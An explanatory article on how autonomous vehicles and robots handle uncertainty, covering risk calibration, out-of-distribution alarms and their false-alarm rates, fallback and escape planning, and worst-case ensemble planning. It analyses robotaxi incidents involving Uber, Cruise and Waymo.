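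Waiting is useful only if the hazard appears in time. *OnCue* (2026) tests planners on road users who emerge from behind an obstruction. With more time to respond, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed reduced its collision rate with cyclists from 59.1% to 5.5%, though another planner, LatentDriver, collided more often. A more conservative version of a simple car-following planner had fewer collisions than a version designed for hidden hazards, but made less progress when the hidden road user was a vehicle.

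### When the predicted risk is wrong

Contingency planners that weight futures by probability need those probabilities to be about right. So does chance-constrained planning, which accepts a plan only if the predicted probability of a collision at each time step is below a limit:

$$P(\text{collision at time } t)\le\delta.$$

A limit of zero would freeze the robot whenever the predictions gave every position a small probability of containing a person. A limit of 5% ignores the least likely outcomes, but it is meaningful only if the predictions are calibrated, meaning that situations with a predicted risk of 5% end in a collision about 5% of the time.

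Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested this on a simulated robot driving 36 metres along a corridor full of pedestrians. They deliberately set the robot's uncertainty about people and its own position too low or too high. The table covers the densest crowd, with at least 100 runs per setting. A collision means coming within 0.8 metres of a person, and the rates are shares of time steps in successful runs.

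| Uncertainty about people | Uncertainty about own position | Predicted risk | Observed collisions | Reached the goal | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Too low | 0.09% | 4.82% | 88% | 47 s |
| Too low | Too high | 0.04% | 5.31% | 47% | 47 s |
| Too high | Too low | 1.59% | 4.06% | 95% | 57 s |
| Too high | Too high | 0.76% | 4.83% | 67% | 47 s |

When both uncertainties were too low, collisions were about 50 times as frequent as predicted. Serfling and colleagues measure the error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 for none), so lower is better. The robot's predictions scored 0.047, only slightly better than the 0.048 that a forecast of zero risk at every step would have scored.

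Exaggerating the uncertainty about people made the robot slower, which Serfling and colleagues describe as the freezing robot problem. The case was mild, since the robot reached its goal more often than under any other setting. Even with the exaggerated uncertainty, its predicted risk was well below the observed rate. Its collision rate fell only because the trip took longer. The robot spent about 2.3 seconds too close to people in both cases (4.06% of 57 seconds with the extra caution and 4.82% of 47 seconds without it).

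Exaggerating both uncertainties made the robot faster again, and it reached the goal much less often. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. Suppose the robot will hit a person only if they are within a particular area of 2 square metres. If the person is equally likely to be anywhere in the 4 square metres around it, the risk is 50%. If the person could be anywhere in 400 square metres, the risk is 0.5%, and a planner with a 5% limit accepts the path because the person's position is so uncertain. A worst-case planner would instead be too cautious, because wider uncertainty gives it a larger area to avoid.

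Dilution probably doesn't explain the whole drop. When uncertainty about people was too low, exaggerating the uncertainty about the robot's position also cut the success rate, from 88% to 47%, although the predicted risk was already close to zero. Serfling and colleagues exaggerated this uncertainty by changing the settings of the robot's localisation system, which may also have made its position estimates worse.

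## Switching to a fallback when an alarm sounds

A car can also plan normally until a detector flags the scene as unfamiliar, then brake, slow down or hand over control. Engineers call this replacement action a fallback. The car is cautious only in scenes that seem to need it, but it depends on its detector to identify them.

### The threshold and its two errors

A detector gives each scene a score, such as the ensemble's disagreement about the chosen plan, and sounds an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. It misses an unfamiliar scene that scores below the threshold and raises a false alarm on a familiar scene that scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes overlap.

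*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tests a detector that predicts whether a robot arm will fail at its task. On 2,772 recorded attempts, 135 of which failed, one threshold flagged 80% of the failures and 2.0% of the successes. A lower threshold flagged 96% of the failures and 6.1% of the successes.

A missed alarm may let a dangerous action go ahead. False alarms cause needless shutdowns, and *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they can teach operators to ignore the alerts.

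An alarm can also be correct but late. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks a prediction network's errors to detect a lasting change in their pattern. It can calculate each error only after the other vehicles have moved. The engineer sets a limit on false alarms, and the method keeps the detection delay as short as that limit allows. A stricter limit lengthens the delay because the monitor needs more evidence before it raises an alarm. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop will need 20 metres if the alarm comes one second late.

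### When danger is rare, most alarms are false

Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm in 5% of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes there are 100 unfamiliar ones, of which it catches 95. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, if $p$ is the share of unfamiliar scenes, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

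$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}.$$

If the car brakes at every alarm, 98% of its braking is unnecessary. Braking is still worthwhile if the harm it prevents in an unfamiliar scene is more than about 54 times the harm it causes each time. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

This problem often goes unnoticed in tests because they contain many failures. In the robot-arm recordings, one attempt in 20 failed, so about two thirds of the alarms at the higher threshold were real. If one attempt in 1,000 failed, only 4% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

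A low false-alarm rate per decision can still produce frequent alarms, because a car makes many decisions. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tested an alarm for conflicts with other road users on about six minutes of ordinary driving recordings, with two decisions per second. The first version raised nine false alarms, all after the system had labelled a routine pass "uncertain" and counted it as half a conflict. A repaired version raised two, which is only 0.3% of decisions but still one every three minutes. The repaired version also used hysteresis, meaning that the alarm switches on at one score and off at a lower one. This mainly stopped the alarm from flickering.

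Frequent alarms do little harm when the fallback does the same job well. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a learned controller for a power grid hands over to a conventional optimiser when model uncertainty is high. With a tolerated miss rate of 10%, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the learned controller's excess constraint cost in critical situations. At 20%, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. The optimiser also earned higher rewards than the learned controller in critical situations, so frequent takeovers had little downside, whereas frequent braking would keep a car from making progress.

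### Braking when the candidate paths disagree

Wintel and colleagues tested the simplest response, braking. Their car normally follows one of 128 candidate paths, chosen at random. The safety rule computes the speed that each path implies and sets the target speed to zero if the variance of these speeds exceeds a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.4, a few of the 128 paths can stop the car. If most paths continue at 3 metres per second, the variance passes the threshold once six stop. At 10 metres per second, one is enough. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter at higher speeds, and Wintel and colleagues do not expect it to work in other settings.

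The rule was tested in CARLA on two benchmarks. Longest6 has heavy traffic and uses the training towns. LAV has lighter traffic and uses two towns that were not in the training data.

| Benchmark | Rule | Vehicle collisions per km | Timeouts | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 | None | 1.10 | 0.16 | 91.8% | 62.6 |
| | Threshold 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 90.1% | 61.9 |
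| | Threshold 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.17 | 91.6% | 61.6 |
| LAV | None | 0.37 | 0.04 | 98.7% | 76.4 |
| | Threshold 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 98.9% | 78.1 |
| | Threshold 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 98.7% | 77.1 |

On Longest6, the 0.4 threshold reduced collisions by 7% but increased timeouts by a quarter, and the driving score fell slightly. The car brakes more readily with the lower threshold, yet collisions did not fall at all, which suggests that much of the difference is noise. The results on LAV are more consistent, but the 1.7-point gain in driving score is still small compared with the spread of 4 to 5 points between repeated evaluations.

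Any rule that slows a car might reduce collisions, so Wintel and colleagues tested making the car drive 0.5 or 1 km/h slower throughout LAV, where it averaged about 8 km/h. The larger reduction raised the driving score about as much as the brake rule did, but caused more timeouts. This is some evidence that the rule brakes at useful moments.

The drop from 1.10 to 1.02 collisions per kilometre is hard to reconcile with how rarely the braking rule should apply. Wintel and colleagues report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames from one full Longest6 evaluation. That is fewer than seven frames, or about a third of a second in ten hours of driving. The drop amounts to roughly four collisions over the benchmark's 54 kilometres, and so little braking could hardly prevent that many. Either the percentage is wrong or the drop has another cause.

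Wintel and colleagues also inspected the 100 most uncertain moments of one evaluation. Of these, 83 involved other road users and 17 had no visible cause. Seven included a collision and nine more showed other unsafe behaviour, so a car that braked at all 100 would usually have braked unnecessarily. An evaluation has about 60 collisions on average, so most of the collisions happened at other times.

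The spread of paths from a single diffusion model is also a doubtful sign that conditions are unfamiliar because, as Wintel and colleagues acknowledge, it mixes uncertainty about the model with uncertainty about the outcome.

### Caution that rises by degrees

A fallback can be applied in stages. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes restricting the system's actions when a signal first crosses its limit, switching to a conservative policy if the signal stays past the limit, and requiring human approval if the risk stays high. Engineers would set the thresholds by weighing missed detections, false alarms, delays and reviewers' workload.

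A planner can even become cautious without a threshold. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, built one for "long-tail" cases, the rare situations that a training set covers poorly. It trains $n$ models of how other road users move, each on a different random sample of the data, and chooses

$$a=\arg\max_a\;\min_k\;Q_k(a).$$

Here $Q_k(a)$ is the expected total reward of action $a$ if traffic moves as model $k$ predicts. The ten possible actions include braking as hard as possible. A collision subtracts 500 points from the reward, so a higher risk of collision directly lowers $Q_k(a)$.

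This is worst-case planning over an ensemble. In familiar cases the models' estimates are close together, and the car drives efficiently. In rare cases the estimates spread out, and braking often has the highest worst-case estimate. The car drove on in one example with 218 training episodes and braked in another with 17.

Zhou and colleagues tested the planner on 300 versions of an unprotected left turn in CARLA, some of which had no training data, and ran each version 50 times. They compared it with a planner that uses a single model and with one that avoids every position another vehicle could physically reach.

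| Planner | Runs without collision | Without collision, rare cases | Speed (m/s) | Speed, rare cases | Speed, typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 96.6% | 94.0% | 4.95 | 4.56 | 5.25 |
| Worst case over five models | 100% | 100% | 3.95 | 1.57 | 4.95 |
| Avoids every reachable position | 100% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.80 | 2.85 |

The ensemble planner was as safe as the most conservative planner and nearly four times as fast. Compared with the single-model planner, it slowed by only 6% in typical cases and by two thirds in rare ones. This is good evidence that worst-case planning over an ensemble can add caution mainly in rare cases, but the experiment covers one junction and includes no planner that averages over the ensemble.

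The results leave out unfinished trips. Zhou and colleagues report that their planner sometimes outputs a speed of zero in risky cases, and they acknowledge that worst-case planning can cause deadlocks. A low average speed may therefore reflect both slow turns and turns that never happened. The speeds are also inconsistent, because the overall figures match the other two columns only if rare cases make up 43% of the total for the single model, 30% for the ensemble and 89% for the most conservative planner.

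The car drove more cautiously with a larger ensemble, as one would expect when the planner takes the minimum over the models. With two models, 99.2% of runs were free of collisions, at a speed of 4.57 metres per second. With five models, all runs were free of collisions and the speed fell to 3.95 metres per second. Going from five to twenty models slowed the car by another 19%, to 3.19 metres per second, without any measurable gain in safety, since all runs were again free of collisions.

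### Margins that widen with uncertainty

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, adjust the distance a car keeps from others at junctions without traffic lights. A learned policy proposes an action, and a filter changes it as little as possible to satisfy a safety condition. Leaving out a correction for modelling errors, the condition is

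$$h_{t+1}-h_t\;\ge\;-\lambda h_t-\delta(\sigma),$$

where $h$ is the squared distance to an obstacle minus the squared minimum distance. The car may use up only part of its remaining margin at each step. If $h$ is 50 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, $h$ may fall by 5. The extra term $\delta$ depends on uncertainty $\sigma$, which combines the disagreement of five networks with the spread of outcomes that each one predicts. If $\delta$ is 2, $h$ may fall by 7, and if $\delta$ is −2, it may fall by only 3.

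The term is positive whenever uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, so the filter is looser than the standard one most of the time and stricter only in the most uncertain 5% of cases.

The table compares this filter with a fixed one, with no filter, and with Recovery RL, an existing method that switches to a separate recovery policy when the estimated risk of a violation passes a threshold. A violation is a collision or a traffic-rule infraction that ends the episode. The last column shows violations divided by the share of episodes in which the car did not freeze.

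| Task | Controller | Succeeded | Froze | Violation | Violation, if not frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random destination | No filter | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 10% |
| | Fixed margins | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 33% |
| | Adaptive margins | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 5% |
| | Recovery RL | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% | 26% |
| Dense left turn | No filter | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% | 16% |
| | Fixed margins | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% | 29% |
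| | Adaptive margins | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8% |
| | Recovery RL | 36.9% | 47.3% | 15.8% | 30% |

The car with fixed margins had few violations mainly because it rarely moved. In the dense left turn, it had fewer violations in total than the adaptive version, but many more in the episodes where it kept moving. This was partly because it also froze during training, and so gathered too little varied experience to learn to drive well.

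Fixed margins may not be as bad as this comparison suggests. Li and colleagues chose the filter's settings by searching for the lowest violation rate, which favours settings that make the car freeze. A looser fixed margin might have done much better, but they don't report testing one. Recovery RL's poor result is also limited evidence against alarms, because it comes from one threshold on predicted risk, not from a detector of unfamiliar scenes.

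### Asking a human

The adaptive variant of robust imitative planning requests a path from an expert when the models' scores for the chosen plan vary too much. The car follows the expert's path, and the system updates its models with the new example. The car should then need less help in similar scenes.

Filos and colleagues set the threshold on a validation set so that the detector misses a chosen share of dangerous scenes. They tested the variant on the CARNOVEL tasks where the ordinary planner did worst. The success rate rose as the expert supplied more demonstrations, which is evidence that the system can learn from the help it requests.

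The tests show less about how the system would work with a person. The "human" in them was CARLA's autopilot, which responds immediately and is not fatigued by repeated requests. Fixing the miss rate does not determine the number of false alarms, and Filos and colleagues do not report how often an ordinary trip would trigger a request. With the detector in the base-rate example, a driver would answer more than 50 needless requests for every useful one.

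Learning from the requests also has two drawbacks, which Filos and colleagues acknowledge but do not solve. The variant needs many examples, and it is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on new examples loses what it learned from old ones. A car could get better at roundabouts but worse at ordinary junctions.

### Keeping an escape within reach

A fallback may itself be dangerous. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each recovery manoeuvre before carrying it out, but if none passes, it brakes, even though braking has not passed the same check. This could be dangerous if, for example, the vehicle stopped on a railway crossing.

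Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, require the vehicle to have a safe escape before it needs one. (MPC, or model predictive control, plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again.) Their example is a delivery drone that uses a neural network to see. If the network fails, the drone can no longer avoid obstacles in the air, but once it has landed in a field it doesn't need to see. The landed states form a recovery set, a set of states in which a simple policy, here leaving the motors off, can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely without the failed sensor.

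A busy road is not in the recovery set, so a drone that lands as soon as the alarm sounds might come down in traffic. At every step, the method therefore computes two plans:

1. A normal plan heads for the goal.
2. An escape plan reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, whatever the wind and sensor errors do within set bounds.

The normal plan and the escape plan must begin with the same action, so that if the alarm sounds one step later, the drone can still follow the rest of the escape plan. The normal plan can be efficient because only the escape plan has to allow for the worst disturbances and sensor errors.

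In one simulation, the drone had to cross a road. It slowed down near the road while it could still land on the near side, and crossed only after it had found an escape to the far side. A version that looked for an escape only after its vision failed came down on the road. In another simulation, a drone lost its vision while landing. The method made it climb away, but the drone crashed when it used a planner that assumed its vision would always work. Both simulations used a perfect detector.

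The method makes the vehicle somewhat cautious even when no alarm sounds, as when the drone slowed near the road. The engineer also has to decide how large a vision error the planner should tolerate. Tolerating larger errors makes normal operation more cautious but triggers the fallback less often.

### Setting the threshold from recorded failures

Sinha and colleagues tested the method with a real detector on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, where the fallback was to brake to a stop. They trained the aircraft's vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The detector was a separate network trained to reconstruct the clear-morning images, and it gave high scores to images it reconstructed badly.

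To set the threshold, they recorded 100 runs and noted the detector's score at the first moment in each run when the vision error became too large. The method, called conformal prediction, uses the ranking of these scores. With 99 recorded faults, for example, a new fault of the same kind has a 4% chance of scoring below the fourth-lowest. If the threshold is at that score, the detector will miss about 4% of such faults. In general,

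$$P(\text{miss}\mid\text{fault})\;\le\;\delta+\frac{1}{n+1}+D,$$

where $\delta$ is the engineer's setting, $n$ is the number of recorded faults and $D$ measures how far the new faults differ from the recorded ones, from 0 to 1. A guaranteed miss rate of 5% requires at least 20 recorded faults. With fewer, the detector has to sound all the time.

In 900 test runs, the miss rate stayed within the bound and there were almost no false alarms, even at a tolerated risk of 5%. At 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed. This is much better than the brake rule's result in CARLA, though the task is far simpler.

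The test doesn't show how well the aircraft would perform when faults are rare. Even with no false alarms in 900 fault-free runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 300. If one run in 1,000 had a real fault, that could mean three false alarms for each real one. A false alarm is also serious here because the system can't return to normal operation after the fallback starts.

The guarantee also covers only faults like the recorded ones. If fog produces errors that the detector scores as normal, $D$ can be large enough to make the bound meaningless.

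### Setting the threshold from familiar data

Seo and colleagues had no recordings of the unfamiliar failures that their safety filter was meant to prevent, so they set its threshold by conformal prediction on familiar data. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about how many failures the filter will miss.

The filter counts too much model uncertainty as a failure. It learns, inside a model of the world, which situations the robot couldn't escape by any action. Before the robot takes an action that would lead to such a situation, the filter replaces it with the safest action available.

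In a simulation where a car had to avoid an area missing from its training data, the filter's accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut recognition of unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 cut recognition of safe states to 85%.

Seo and colleagues also tested how best to measure disagreement. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

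| What the filter avoids | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and ordinary disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Known failures and adjusted disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Ordinary disagreement is the variance of the models' central predictions. The adjusted measure is the uncertainty of the combined prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions. If two models predict positions 3 centimetres apart, ordinary disagreement is the same whatever their margins of error. The adjusted measure is high if each prediction has a margin of 1 centimetre either way, and low if the margin is 10 centimetres.

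The robot failed least with the ordinary measure but left 28% of attempts unfinished. With the adjusted measure, it failed almost as rarely and left far fewer attempts unfinished. It also had a third fewer failures than with the filter for known failures only, although most of the prevented failures became unfinished attempts instead of successes.

The filter also worked on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded movement sequences that had toppled the tower, the tower fell less often with this filter than with one that ignored uncertainty.

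### What an alarm adds to a pessimistic rule

An alarm is useful even if most of its warnings are false, as long as the alternative is to be cautious everywhere. Suppose the car in the base-rate example crashes in 20% of unfamiliar scenes with a normal plan and 5% with a cautious one, and that the cautious plan adds ten seconds to every scene where the car uses it.

| Design | Crashes in 100,000 scenes | Added delay |
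|---|---|---|
| Never cautious | 20 | none |
| Always cautious | 5 | 278 hours |
| Cautious after an alarm | 5.75 | 14 hours |
| Cautious in a random 5% of scenes | 19.25 | 14 hours |

Switching to a fallback only when an alarm sounds gives almost all the safety of constant caution with about a twentieth of the delay. But if the detector is no better than chance, the car is still delayed and gains almost no safety. The ensemble scores were close to chance at recognising new cities in real recordings.

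Zhou and colleagues found, however, that worst-case planning over an ensemble already becomes less cautious where the models agree. An alarm based on the same models' disagreement therefore adds no new information about the scene, but it can add a response outside the planner's list of options, such as calling for help when every candidate path is bad. An alarm adds information only if it uses a different signal, such as the reconstruction error in the aircraft test.

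A worst-case planner can also keep the alarm from sounding by choosing a plan that its models agree about. Checking the models' disagreement over several candidate plans would avoid this.

### When the alarm misses

If the alarm fails to sound, a car that relies on it drives through an unfamiliar scene as if it were ordinary. Sinha and colleagues' safety proof assumes that the alarm sounds no later than the first large vision error. If it sounds later or not at all, the escape plan may start from the wrong position. Seo and colleagues also warn that a prediction can be classed as familiar and still be wrong.

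A pessimistic rule gives some protection against an alarm threshold that is slightly too high, because it responds to any disagreement among the models, however small, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that all the models share.

A limit that applies whether or not an alarm sounds is a better safeguard against that kind of miss, provided it doesn't rely on the same models. Li and colleagues' filter always keeps a minimum distance based on the measured positions of other vehicles. It was looser than the standard filter in most situations, but violations still fell from 10.1% without a filter to 4.5% with it. Such a limit protects only against hazards that the car's sensors detect, and a wide limit makes the car freeze again, which the alarm was meant to avoid.

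## Robotaxis that stop when unsure

Companies that run driverless cars do not publish whether their planners use a worst-case or an average rule, so events on public roads can't show which rule works better. They do show what can happen when a car stops, or keeps going, in a situation its software handles badly. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian when it failed to brake, and a Cruise robotaxi (a driverless taxi) injured another when it moved instead of staying still. Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets by waiting during a power cut, and later drove into closed freeway lanes.

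### A one-second delay in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her and where it expected her to go.

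| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
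| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which were evidence that she was walking across the road. It also was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing this way.

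Combining these predictions more pessimistically would have made little difference, because until 1.5 seconds before impact even the worst of them placed her path outside the car's lane. The repeated changes in her classification were a better warning that something was wrong, but the software responded only by starting to track her afresh.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had added a one-second delay before any emergency braking. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and added it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software would check the hazard and the human operator could take over. But the car gave no alert when the delay began, and the operator had been looking down at her phone.

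After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car was going 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit her. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor.

Braking without the delay would still not have prevented the crash. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. The looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash would have reduced it to roughly 23 mph. Braking from the first "bicycle" classification, 2.6 seconds before impact, could have stopped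 the car in time at about 5 metres per second squared, well within the software's maximum of 7. To avoid the crash, the car therefore had to brake before it was sure what was ahead.

Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

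Needless braking can also be dangerous. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. Some of these may have followed unexpected braking, though rear-end crashes are also common in ordinary traffic. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before, so this is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed.

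### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The woman entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and braking at that moment would have avoided hitting her. The robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second later. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths it predicted for the woman and the other car were already consistent with the two colliding, but its software did not account for that possibility.

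The Cruise robotaxi performed worst after the impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between staying still and pulling over according to the type of collision. It mistook this one for a side impact and pulled over. Cruise also reported a mapping error, in which the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

Such a manoeuvre aims to reach a stopped state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Pulling over can be sensible after a side impact in moving traffic, since a stationary car may block an ambulance or cause another crash. But here someone was trapped underneath, so any movement was dangerous. Even a design that guarantees a safe fallback can fail if the car's estimate of its starting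 state is wrong.

The car could have stayed still, which would have been much safer. Remote staff were connected to it within five seconds of the impact and could see that it was already pulling over. If it had waited for them, they could have kept it where it was. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. If so, trying to avoid blocking traffic contributed to the injury.

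The woman bore the worst of the cost, with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay still in the same circumstances. By January 2025, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had gone out of business. (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates vehicle safety in the US.)

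### Waiting for an answer in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Sometimes the car also sends Waymo a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

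A small increase in requests can cause a long wait. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute there is little waiting. If the number rises to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after 15 minutes a new request has 300 ahead of it and waits seven and a half minutes. Asking a human is therefore least reliable when one event makes many cars unsure at once, and a test with one car would not reveal this.

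Unlike the freezing robot, these cars often had a usable path and were waiting for permission to take it. Stopping may have been safe for the people inside, but it blocked streets for other drivers. Waymo does not say how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited, so a success rate can't be calculated from the 7,000 crossings.

Stopped cars also trapped one another. According to an analysis at Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, clearing such a jam might require moving particular cars first. That is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

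Waymo paused the service and instructed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in groups. It later began sending the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and firefighters. The information about power cuts is useful because it comes from outside the car. A single dark traffic light could be a local fault or a camera error, but when the whole district has lost power, the car has much less reason to request help.

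### Closed lanes on the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

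California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier fixes. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. It still carries passengers on ordinary streets and tests on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The DMV has given no date for lifting the restriction.

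Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* describes incidents in construction zones earlier in the year. In six cases in Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing a ramp, and in seven in San Francisco, they passed between cones into closed lanes. Waymo suspended freeway driving in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and later resumed freeway service.

Some of these cars did not recognise the construction zone. Others entered it because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Avoiding one danger can therefore lead a car into another, and a planner that gives more weight to the first danger may make this worse.

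Stopping is also riskier on a freeway. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 104 metres from 65 mph, so a car stopped in a freeway lane leaves the drivers behind it much less room for error. Even on slower roads, braking can cause a crash. The recall notice *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) covers 1,194 Cruise vehicles that might brake unexpectedly when a car or cyclist approached from behind.

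Slowing down is not always enough. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

At a construction closure, the safest action is usually to slow down early and stay in an open lane. The cars could probably do this before they passed the cones or signs, but a car already inside the closure had worse options. Behind the patrol cars on Interstate 280, the cars could slow down safely because the police were slowing all traffic.

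Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the Route 101 incident. Road workers were the ones at risk, while the restriction burdened the company and its passengers.

Waymo issued two more recalls later in November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was issued because the vehicles can enter closed freeway lanes, and the other because they can fail to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. Waymo was still developing a fix for the closed-lane problem when it announced the recalls, according to press reports compiled in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

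The recall over hand signals shows how hard it is to set the right level of caution. During a power cut, a car that waits too long blocks the junction, but one that moves too readily may ignore the officer directing traffic there.

### Why a good average can hide rare failures

Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to the company's own figures, reported by Potter. In December 2025, Waymo said its cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. A difference that large over that distance is unlikely to be luck, and it is strong evidence about how the cars perform in everyday driving.

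But an average of this kind mostly reflects everyday driving. The table shows an invented example in which Waymo's cars have four times as many injury crashes as humans in unfamiliar situations and still have 82% fewer overall.

| Situation | Injury crashes, human drivers | Injury crashes, Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 495 | 70 | 86% fewer |
| Unfamiliar | 5 | 20 | four times as many |
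| All | 500 | 90 | 82% fewer |

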